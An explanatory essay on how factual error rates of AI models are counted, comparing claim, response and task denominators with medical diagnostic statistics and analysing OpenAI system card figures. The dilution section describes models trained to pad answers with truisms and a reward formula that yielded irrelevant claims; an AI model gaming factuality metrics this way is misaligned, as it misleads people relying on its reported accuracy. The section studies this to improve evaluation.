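# Units and denominators for reporting factual error rates of AI models

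## What an error rate divides by, and what medicine learned about the question

A factual error rate is the share of an AI model's output that is false. Developers publish these rates to compare models, and buyers and regulators use them to judge how far to rely on a model's answers. The rate is the number of errors divided by a total, which may be the number of statements, replies, finished pieces of work or questions. The choice of total can change the percentage severalfold.

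Suppose someone writing a museum leaflet asks a language model for a short account of Marie Curie's life. The answer has five sentences: Curie grew up in Warsaw, moved to Paris in 1891, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and died in 1936. Only the last is wrong, since Curie died in 1934. The writer then asks for three more paragraphs of five statements each, about Curie's laboratory, students and wartime work with X-rays. All fifteen are true, but the finished leaflet still gives the wrong year of death.

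| Rate | What it divides | In the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Claim error rate | False claims by all claims checked | 1/20 = 5% |
| Response error rate | Responses with at least one false claim by all responses | 1/4 = 25% |
| Task error rate | Tasks whose final result contains a factual error by all tasks | 1/1 = 100% |

A thousand leaflets made the same way, each with one wrong date, would give the same three percentages. If every writer had removed the wrong date before finishing, the task error rate would fall to zero and the other two rates would not change.

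A claim is one checkable statement of fact in a model's output. A response is the model's complete reply to one message, and a task is a piece of work with a goal, which may take many responses or many calls to tools such as a search engine. An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Abstentions do not count as errors, but evaluators differ on whether to include them in the denominator.

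Published figures differ in the same way, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety and performance document for a family of models, uses "hallucination rate" to mean the percentage of factual claims that contain a minor or major error, on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. It later uses the same label for results from SimpleQA, a set of short fact-seeking questions, where the denominator is all the questions. A breakdown in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows this. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 52%. The system card gives the 26% as the hallucination rate.

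For the larger model gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI reported error rates of 4.5% per claim in the ChatGPT test and 40% per SimpleQA question. Much of that gap comes from differences between the tests rather than the units, since they used different questions and the model could search the web only in the ChatGPT test. Still, nobody could tell from the label alone which of the two rates they were looking at.

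### False about the world, or unfaithful to a document

A factual error is a claim that is false about the world, which is a separate fault from unfaithfulness to a supplied document. If the leaflet writer had pasted in an old encyclopedia entry that gave the wrong year of death, 1936, and asked for a summary, a summary that repeated the date would be faithful to the entry but false, and changing the date to the correct year, 1934, would make it true but unfaithful.

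*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, is built on the distinction between hallucination and factuality. It reserves "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the supplied input (intrinsic hallucination) or with the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination), and uses "factuality" for correctness against an outside source. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data therefore makes a factual error without hallucinating. The paper separates the two partly because the remedies differ. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while access to search results can supply the missing knowledge.

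OpenAI uses "hallucination" differently, for "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which comes close to factual error. The stricter usage is useful to developers who want to know what went wrong, but the museum's visitors only need the date to be right. The stricter usage is also harder to apply from outside, because few people can inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. They also add another denominator, since the hallucination rate on their short-question test is wrong answers divided by the questions that the model did not refuse.

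### The two-by-two table

Medical statisticians met the problem of competing denominators decades earlier, when they had to measure how good a diagnostic test was. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, compared X-ray techniques for finding tuberculosis by their sensitivity, the probability of a correct diagnosis in positive cases, and their specificity, the probability of a correct diagnosis in negative ones. Both terms go back to blood tests for syphilis in the early 1900s. Textbooks now derive these measures, and several more, from a table with two rows for the test result and two columns for the truth.

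The counts below come from a study of 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies, as reported by Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. The test measures PSA density, which is the blood level of a protein made by the prostate divided by the volume of the gland. A value of 0.08 or more counts as positive. The biopsy determines whether a man has clinically significant cancer.

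| | Cancer | No cancer | Rate along the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test positive** | a = 489 | b = 1,400 | Positive predictive value = a/(a+b) = 26% |
| **Test negative** | c = 10 | d = 263 | Negative predictive value = d/(c+d) = 96% |
| **Rate down the column** | Sensitivity = a/(a+c) = 98% | Specificity = d/(b+d) = 16% | Prevalence = (a+c)/(a+b+c+d) = 23% |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that test positive, and specificity is the share of cases without it that test negative. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of the whole population that has the condition.

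Sensitivity and positive predictive value have the same numerator, the 489 men who had cancer and tested positive. Dividing by the 499 men who had cancer gives a sensitivity of 98%, while dividing by the 1,889 men who tested positive gives a positive predictive value of 26%. A doctor who told a man with a positive result that the test is "98% accurate" would badly misinform him, since about three in four such men did not have the cancer. In the leaflet example, the choice of denominator likewise determined whether one wrong date counted as 5% or 25%.

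Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cutoff the doctor chooses between a positive and a negative result. In the same study, raising the cutoff from 0.08 to 0.15 lowers sensitivity to 72% and raises specificity to 57%.

The columns of the table need a source of truth, and this is often the weak part. Monaghan and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the biopsy is always right. Yerushalmy could not assume that about chest films, because expert readers disagreed even on the type of film that doctors usually took as the standard. Five experts read the same 1,256 films, and the number they called positive ranged from 50 to 100. One expert's first reading missed 22% of the films that the same expert called positive on a second reading.

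Regulators have since settled on the cautious term "reference standard". The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, defines it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present. Where no such method exists, the FDA advises manufacturers not to use the terms sensitivity and specificity and to report only how often the new test agrees with another one, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

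### One test at several prevalences

CDC (2020), the US public health agency, used values of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in its guidance on antibody tests for past coronavirus infection. If 10,000 people take a test with these values and 1% of them, or 100, have the condition, the test flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 people without the condition, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 people who test positive have the condition, so the positive predictive value is about 15%.

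| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 90.5% |

The test is the same in every row. When the condition is rare, there are so many more healthy people than sick people that a small share of the healthy outnumbers a large share of the sick.

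The general formula is Bayes' rule applied to a test, and Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, print it for both predictive values. The true positives make up sensitivity × prevalence of the population. The false positives make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

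and the same reasoning for people whom the test clears gives:

Negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / ((1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence))

The calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the odds of having the condition before the test by 18 gives the odds after a positive result. At 10% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. At 1%, they start at 1 to 99 and become 18 to 99, or about 15%. This form separates the test's accuracy (the 18) from the prevalence among the people tested (the starting odds).

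A change in how common a condition is also matters with ordinary clinical data. Altman and Bland describe a study of liver scans in which 75% of the patients had an abnormal liver and 88% of the positive scans were correct. If only 25% of patients had an abnormal liver, 45% of the positive scans would be correct. Altman and Bland conclude that predictive values from one study "do not apply universally".

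CDC also describes a way around the problem, which is to retest only the people who tested positive, using a different test of the same quality. At 5% prevalence, a positive result on the first test is right 49% of the time. Retesting raises the positive predictive value to 95% because about half the people taking the second test have antibodies. This works only if the two tests do not tend to fail on the same people.

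### Rates that start from the truth and rates that start from the result

Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the condition whom the test flags. Positive predictive value is the proportion of people flagged by the test who have the condition. A laboratory choosing between two tests needs sensitivity and specificity. A patient with a positive result needs the predictive value, and cannot calculate it from sensitivity without also knowing the specificity and the prevalence.

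Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, attributes the habit of mistaking sensitivity for predictive value to what logicians call confusion of the inverse. A dog probably has four legs, but that does not mean an animal with four legs is probably a dog. Trevethan partly blames loose definitions. Describing sensitivity as a test's ability "to detect a true positive" is correct but omits the essential limit that the calculation covers only people already known to have the condition.

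Of the two, only the predictive value changes directly with prevalence, because prevalence is a term in its formula. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but note that features of the population or the study design can make them vary indirectly with prevalence. For instance, a specialist clinic may see more cases of a disease and more advanced ones. Advanced cases are often easier to detect, so a sensitivity figure from the clinic would be too high for the general public.

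### Naming the test and the condition

The medical approach can be applied to a language model only after someone specifies what counts as the test and what counts as the condition. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state the condition of interest, the reference standard and the intended population for a test, and each of these needs a counterpart for language models. The test can be the model's decision to answer, in which case the condition is that the model has the right answer. Or the test can be the grader, the person or model that decides whether a claim is true, in which case the condition is that the claim is false.

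If the condition is a false claim, the model's true claim error rate corresponds to prevalence. It is not a sensitivity or a predictive value, though readers can easily mistake a bare "5% error rate" for either. Like disease prevalence, it describes a particular population, here the claims the model made in reply to a particular set of prompts, and it may differ for another set. At least one developer already uses the medical vocabulary. In a July 2026 document on its GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI warned that its deliberately difficult safety evaluations were "not prevalence weighted" and so did not reflect rates in real use. The warning concerned unsafe content, but the same reasoning applies to factual errors.

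The medical table also assumes that each patient is counted only once, since FDA writes its guidance for studies without multiple samples from the same patient. Language models break this assumption because they make several claims in one response. The twenty statements about Marie Curie came from four responses to one user, and a model that gets one date wrong may well get the next one wrong for the same reason.

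## Errors per claim: how text is split and counted

To calculate a claim error rate, an evaluator first has to turn prose into a list of claims, usually with the help of another language model. Suppose the museum leaflet contains the sentence "Marie Curie, one of history's most inspiring scientists, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 and died in France in 1936." The evaluator would then:

1. split the sentence into claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone;
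2. discard opinions and other statements that nobody can check, here the remark about inspiration;
3. look for evidence on each remaining claim, in an encyclopedia or through a web search;
4. label each claim "supported" or "unsupported";
5. divide the unsupported claims by all the claims checked.

Researchers usually report factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, rather than the claim error rate. A precision of 95% means a claim error rate of 5% if every unsupported claim is false.

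### From FActScore to VeriScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators divided each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each give one piece of information, and a second group checked these against Wikipedia. The researchers chose such a small unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The share of supported facts was 42.5% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

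The annotators also marked some facts as irrelevant to the person. The published method kept these facts in the denominator but did not count them as supported. This affected PerplexityAI most, which often copied unrelated search results. Its claim error rate was 28.5% by the published method and would have been about 15% without the irrelevant facts.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, an automatic checker that rewrites vague claims, drops irrelevant ones and searches Google for evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's splitting step still produced "claims" such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number", and that its relevance step dropped some claims worth checking. Their checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state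 with any details of time and place needed to identify it. GPT-4's responses contained 2.3 such claims per sentence when it continued passages from nonfiction books but only 0.03 when it wrote stories, so a claim error rate would cover almost none of the text in the stories.

Song and colleagues also had people check 320 claims against search results. The annotators found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. The claim error rate is therefore 3% if inconclusive claims count as correct, 5% if they are left out and 45% if they count as errors. VeriScore counts them as errors, merging contradicted and inconclusive claims into "unsupported". *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports the two groups separately, and claims that merely lacked support were the largest group for every model tested. Evaluators need separate counts to measure how often a model's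 claims are wrong rather than hard to confirm.

The basic method has changed little since 2024. *VeriFastScore* (2025) introduces a faster version of VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) went back to whole sentences for its main results because splitting them into atomic facts took much more computation. Most newer research is about how to split text and how to handle length.

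### One sentence, two splits

The checkable part of the sentence about Curie contains one mistake, the year of death. Its claim error rate depends on the split.

| Split | Claims | Claim error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. Curie died in France in 1936. | 1/2 = 50% |
| Fine | Curie won a Nobel Prize. The prize was in Chemistry. The prize was for 1911. Curie died in France. Curie died in 1936. | 1/5 = 20% |

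Finer splitting does not always lower the rate. If the fine list also included "Curie died in France in 1936", the wrong year would count twice and the rate would be 2/6, or 33%. Song and colleagues show SAFE splitting a remark about one museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is among the best Napoleonic museums in the world. The effect seems to be small in ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that removing duplicates changed most scores by no more than two percent, and one by almost four.

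*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied seven splitting methods to the same stored biographies. For the biographies written by GPT-4, the average number of claims ranged from 36 to 78, and the share of claims that were supported ranged from 35.6% to 56.1%. The claim error rate for the same texts therefore ranged from 44% to 64%, depending on the splitting method.

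The number of claims explains little of that range. The methods with the fewest and the most claims gave similar supported shares, 54.8% and 51.1%. The 35.6% came from a method that relied on grammatical parsing, and about one in six of the claims it extracted from GPT-4's text were not in the original sentences. GPT-4 scored below ChatGPT and the open model Alpaca 65B under that method, but above both under the other six. Inaccurate splitting distorted the scores more here than fine splitting did, and Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting any extracted claim that the original sentence does not support.

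Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) designed *TriQua* to combine the benefits of both kinds of split. Their example is a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore treats this as one claim, so a wrong year makes all of it unsupported. TriQua stores a core statement (France has 64.5 million people) with two qualifiers, the date and the exclusion. The grader sees all three together but can mark each wrong separately, so an answer with the wrong year loses a third of the credit. Repeated units count only once.

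On FActScore's biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore using the same underlying model. The gain is small, and the human scores count atomic facts, which favors a method with small units.

Evaluators have not agreed on the best way to split text into claims. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very fine nor very coarse splitting is ideal, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that splitting does not consistently improve later fact-checking. *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes grading the split itself, for instance by testing whether the extracted claims together cover the original text. Until there is a standard, claim error rates are comparable only if they come from the same splitting method.

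### Pooled and per-response averages

Evaluators also have to combine claims from many responses. Suppose a model gives a short response with two claims, one of them false, and a long response with 18 true claims. Pooling all the claims gives an error rate of 1/20, or 5%. Averaging the two responses' error rates gives (50% + 0%)/2 = 25%. If the false claim were in the long response instead, the pooled rate would still be 5%, but the average would fall to (0% + 5.6%)/2 = 2.8%.

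The pooled rate is the chance that a claim picked at random from everything the model wrote is false. The per-response average is the chance that a claim is false when a response is picked at random first and then a claim is picked at random from it, which gives more weight to each claim in a short response. In the leaflet the two are equal because all four responses had five claims.

Published descriptions of the same score can differ on whether it is averaged over responses or pooled. Min and colleagues define FActScore as an average over responses, while *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes it as supported facts divided by all facts generated, which pools the facts across responses.

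Papers also differ in how they handle responses that contain no claims. Min and colleagues leave out responses in which the model declined to answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces five methods for training models to be more accurate, gives a response without claims a precision of zero. This equals an error rate of 100%, even though the response contains no false claims.

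### Dilution

Adding easy true claims to an answer lowers its claim error rate. In the leaflet, the fifteen true statements that followed the first response reduced the rate from 20% to 5%. In general, adding m true claims to a text with e errors in n claims changes the rate from e/n to e/(n + m).

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to fill biographies with statements that are true of almost anyone, and trained another copy to repeat safe facts in different words. The model's normal biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the trivial ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones. In a second experiment, they falsified about half of the supported claims in normal biographies and then added padding. With enough of it, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

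Their remedy is a filter that runs before checking. It removes claims that follow from other claims in the text, or from a list of truisms such as "this person exists", and gives more weight to informative claims. With the filter, normal biographies scored 49.6%, trivial ones 36.2% and repetitive ones 21.9%. The filter depends on a good list of truisms for each subject, which a person or a language model can write, and on a language model correctly judging whether one claim follows from another.

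Dilution can also be unintentional. One training method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced rewards a model partly by S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A response with one claim earns 1/2 if the claim is supported, while a response with nine supported claims and no others earns 9/10. The formula doesn't measure whether the claims answer the question, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the count, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

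Longer answers can have higher error rates. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, perhaps because models begin with the best-known facts and their early mistakes lead to later ones. A long answer can therefore have a lower error rate because of padding or a higher one because it includes difficult details, and readers cannot tell which from the percentage alone.

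### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is to publish counts next to the rate. Multiplying the averages that Min and colleagues published gives approximate figures for their three systems, with irrelevant facts counted as unsupported:

| System | Claim error rate | Unsupported claims per 1,000 words | Unsupported claims per response | Supported claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
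| InstructGPT | 57.5% | 137 | 15 | 11 |
| ChatGPT | 41.7% | 94 | 14 | 20 |
| PerplexityAI | 28.5% | 77 | 12 | 29 |

ChatGPT had a much lower claim error rate than InstructGPT, mainly because its biographies contained nearly twice as many supported claims. They contained only slightly fewer unsupported claims.

The denominator of errors per 1,000 words does not depend on how the text is split into claims, but the number of errors still does. Padding also lowers this rate, even when it contains no claims, because pleasantries and opinions add words. The number of correct claims per response measures how much correct information a reader gets, but it rises with every correct claim added, however trivial.

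Another approach is to combine precision with a measure of how much the answer covers. The most common formula is F1 at K, or F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE and Song and colleagues adopted. With S supported claims out of T, and K as the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain:

Precision: P = S/T

Recall: R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

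Three invented responses show what the formula does:

| Response | Supported claims | Claim error rate | F1@K, K = 20 | F1@K, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 of 5 | 20% | 32% | 89% |
| Long | 16 of 20 | 20% | 80% | 89% |
| Short, plus 15 truisms | 19 of 20 | 5% | 95% | 97% |

F1@K prevents a model from scoring well by saying very little, but a model can still score well by padding. The padded response gets the best score at both values of K.

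The choice of K also has a large effect on scores. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. A model's score can therefore drop when the evaluator adds models that make more claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favors longer outputs. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and a later one 43.5. They attribute the drop to shorter responses, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16.

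Jafari and colleagues call a target number of facts (K) "brittle", because the right number depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. Instead, they extract a list of reference facts from outside sources, weight each by importance, and measure how many the response covers. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) keeps F1@K but compares each response with a fixed set of facts from an expected answer. Adding truisms to a response doesn't raise recall measured against such a list unless they are on it, though it still improves precision. However, someone has to draw up the list, and Liu and colleagues report precision alone because they consider both K and reference facts too subjective.

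A third kind of correction applies to HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adjusts for this by running several models at different levels of verbosity, estimating how much the score rises with length, and subtracting that amount. A response of 2,000 characters keeps its score, each further 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter responses get a bonus. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, fell from 64.2 to 50.9, and from first to last among the five models compared.

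An evaluator could do the same for claim error rates by asking each model for short and long answers to the same questions. The correction would need a new estimate for each test, since OpenAI's penalties range from 0.20 to 3.92 points across four versions of HealthBench. It also penalizes all length equally, so an answer that is long because the question is hard loses as much as one full of padding. OpenAI prints the unadjusted score and the average length next to the adjusted score, so readers can judge the correction.

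### Where the claim error rate is useful

The claim error rate works well for comparing models when the content is fixed, for example when two models write biographies of the same people at about the same length. The splitting method, the evidence and the grader must also be the same. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, the value of K or the grader moved the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

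Counting errors per claim also helps identify weak topics, because each error belongs to a particular claim. In the FActScore study, the share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure. A museum could use that result by checking the leaflets about little-known scientists first.

The rate is much less useful to someone who has to rely on a whole response. Min and colleagues tested two open models of the same size, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, and both had a supported share of about 37%. But Vicuna's biographies averaged 46 claims and Alpaca's 17, so an editor would have had to handle roughly 29 unsupported claims per biography from Vicuna and 11 from Alpaca.

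## Errors per response: why a small claim rate becomes a larger one

An editor who prints a model's answers unedited needs to know the response error rate. It is usually higher than the claim error rate because each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) states in a footnote that claim-level error rates are "far lower" than response-level ones because most responses contain many claims. The size of the gap depends on how many claims each response contains, how much the errors cluster in the same responses, and whether minor errors count.

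### From one claim to many

Let p be the claim error rate, so that each claim is true with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Two claims are then both true with probability (1 − p)², and n claims are all true with probability (1 − p)^n. The response contains at least one error in every other case:

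Response error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims in a response are true is 0.95^10, or 0.599. About 40% of such responses contain at least one error.

| Claim error rate | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

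For short, accurate responses, the response error rate is close to n × p. Five claims with a 1% error rate give a response error rate of 4.9%, compared with 5% for n × p. As responses get longer, n × p increasingly overstates the response error rate, because it counts every error, even when several are in the same response. Responses with fifty claims at a 5% error rate contain 2.5 errors on average, but 8% of them contain none.

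A publisher can also work backwards from the response error rate it can accept. To keep 95% of ten-claim responses free of errors, the model needs a claim error rate of about 0.5%. For responses with 40 claims, it needs about 0.13%.

When responses vary in length, using the average number of claims in the formula overstates the share of responses that contain an error. Suppose half of a model's responses have two claims and half have 18, for an average of ten. At a claim error rate of 5%, 10% of the short responses and 60% of the long ones contain an error, which is 35% of all responses. Using the average of ten claims in the formula gives 40%.

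### When errors fall together

Errors in a text are usually not independent. A model that gives the wrong year for Marie Curie's death may then also get her age at death and the date of an anniversary wrong. Some subjects are also much harder than others, as FActScore showed with biographies of famous and obscure people. Errors therefore tend to cluster, so at a given claim error rate, more responses are error-free than if errors were independent.

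Suppose that every response from a model has ten claims. The claim error rate is 1% in the 90% of responses about familiar subjects and 41% in the 10% about obscure ones, so the overall claim error rate is still 5%. About 10% of the responses about familiar subjects and nearly all of those about obscure ones contain an error, so the response error rate is 19%, less than half of what the formula gives.

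If every response has n claims and the claim error rate is p, the response error rate is between p and n × p. It equals p when every claim in each wrong response is wrong, and n × p when no response has more than one error. With ten claims per response and a claim error rate of 5%, it can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The leaflet, with five claims per response and the same claim error rate, was at the upper limit of 25% because there was only one error.

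Between these limits, statisticians often use the beta-binomial distribution. Instead of two kinds of response, it has a continuous range. Each response gets its own error probability from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with mean p, and each claim in that response is then false with that probability. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve:

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

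Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between two claims in the same response. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the claims in a response are either all true or all false. For values between these:

Response error rate = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)]

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.45 and β is 8.55. The first factor is 8.55/9, or 0.95, which is the chance that the first claim is true. The second is slightly higher, at 9.55/10, or 0.955, because a true first claim makes it more likely that the response is one of the more accurate ones. The ten factors multiply to 0.70, so the response error rate is 30%.

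| Correlation ρ | Chance that a second claim is false if the first is | Response error rate | False claims per wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 14% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 10 |

All five rows have ten claims per response and a claim error rate of 5%. Stronger clustering means fewer responses with errors, which helps a reader who can throw those responses away, but it does not reduce the total number of false claims an editor has to find. A developer that has graded individual claims can estimate ρ from those grades. Clustering also affects how many responses a reliable test needs.

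### Counting only major errors

The response error rate also falls if the evaluator ignores small mistakes. If s is the share of false claims that are major, and errors are independent, the formula becomes:

Share of responses with a major error = 1 − (1 − s × p)^n

If s is 20%, a claim error rate of 5% means that 1% of claims contain a major error. Then 10% of ten-claim responses contain a major error, while 40% contain an error of any size. A severity rule can therefore close most of the gap between the two published rates without any clustering, though deciding which errors are major is a separate grading problem.

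### The GPT-5 chart of August 2025

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card allows a rough test of these formulas. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both rates and the average number of correct claims per response for four models. Dividing the number of correct claims by the share of claims that were correct gives the total number of claims, which for gpt-5-thinking is 7.2/0.955, or about 7.5 per response.

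| Model | Claim error rate | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent | Responses with a major error, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The reported figures are far below the calculated ones for every model. For gpt-5-thinking, the two published rates are almost the same, which could make it seem that responses contain about one claim each. Different definitions partly explain the gap. OpenAI states in the card that the claim error rate counts minor and major errors, while the response error rate counts only responses with at least one major error.

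Clustering alone could produce these results only if it were extreme. The gpt-5-thinking responses contained 0.34 false claims on average (7.5 claims × 4.5%). If these were all in 4.8% of the responses, each wrong response would contain about seven false claims, nearly as many as the total number of claims in an average response. In the beta-binomial formula, ρ would have to be about 0.97. Models sometimes get a whole answer wrong, but it is hard to believe they almost never make an isolated mistake.

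The severity rule alone could explain the reported rates. If errors were independent, gpt-5-thinking's reported 4.8% would mean that about one in seven of its false claims was major. The share would be about one in five for each of the other three models, and both figures seem plausible.

A combination of clustering and the severity rule fits equally well. With a correlation of 0.3 between major errors in the same response, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's false claims would be major instead of 14%, and the response error rate would still be 4.8%. The published data are therefore not enough to determine how much each contributes. OpenAI could have resolved this by also reporting the share of responses with any error or, better, the number of responses with no errors, one error, two errors and so on.

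The chart also shows that the two rates can improve by different amounts. The claim error rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than that of o3, while its share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. If errors were independent and errors of any size counted, the response error rate would have fallen from 70% to 29%, a 58% drop, which is smaller than the drop in the claim error rate. The larger published drop suggests that major errors became a smaller share of all errors, although a change in how errors cluster could also have contributed.

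### One model in two system cards

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, uses nearly the same pair of definitions: the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one major factual error. The prompts were again representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Marina Lyubimova, writing for the website Aigazine, reported these results from the new card:

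| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The GPT-5 Thinking figures rest on Lyubimova's account, which is a weak source, but some of the other figures have better support. A Mashable story, reposted as techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2* (2025), also gives 5.8% for GPT-5.2 with web browsing. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that 91.2% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers with search were "without errors", which matches the 8.8% error rate in Lyubimova's account. For GPT-5.2, the announcement implies 6.1% instead of 5.8%. Part of that difference may come from settings, since OpenAI ran the announcement's factuality tests at maximum reasoning effort.

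If the announcement and the card match at 8.8% because they describe the same measurement, then "answers without errors" in the announcement means answers without a *major* error. Some of those answers would contain minor ones.

If Lyubimova's figures are right, GPT-5 Thinking's claim error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1% between August and December, while its response error rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A more accurate model would normally do better on both measures. OpenAI notes that comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models, so the model may have changed, but such a change does not easily explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions.

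A change in the number of claims per response could explain it. In August, the model made about 0.34 false claims per response. At the same number, a claim error rate of 1.1% would require about 31 claims per response, four times as many as before. The model might have written longer answers, the prompts might have called for more detail, or the grader might have split the same text into more claims. With 31 claims per response, and assuming errors are independent, about 22% of false claims would have to be major to give the reported 7.3%. That is close to the shares calculated for o3 and GPT-4o in August.

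If responses instead still had 7.5 claims, they would contain only 0.08 false claims on average, and nearly nine in ten of those would have to be major errors, each in a different response. This is possible if OpenAI changed how the grader recognized or classified errors, but it would be a large change from August.

Other results in the August card make the first explanation more plausible. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking's claim error rate appears to be between 0.7% and 1.0% on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, compared with 4.5% on ChatGPT prompts. The grading also differed. OpenAI says o3 first listed all the relevant factual claims in each response, then checked them in batches of ten. So the same model could have a claim error rate of 4.5% or about 1% in the same month, depending on the prompts and the grading.

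Long answers would still need checking before publication even if their claim error rate were low. At an error rate of 1.0% per claim, a biography with 40 claims would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error if the errors were independent.

This shows that the August and December figures do not form a trend, but it does not settle what happened between the two cards. Comparisons within the December card are safer because OpenAI tested those models together. In that card, the three models rank in the same order on both rates, with GPT-5.2 best and GPT-5.1 worst.

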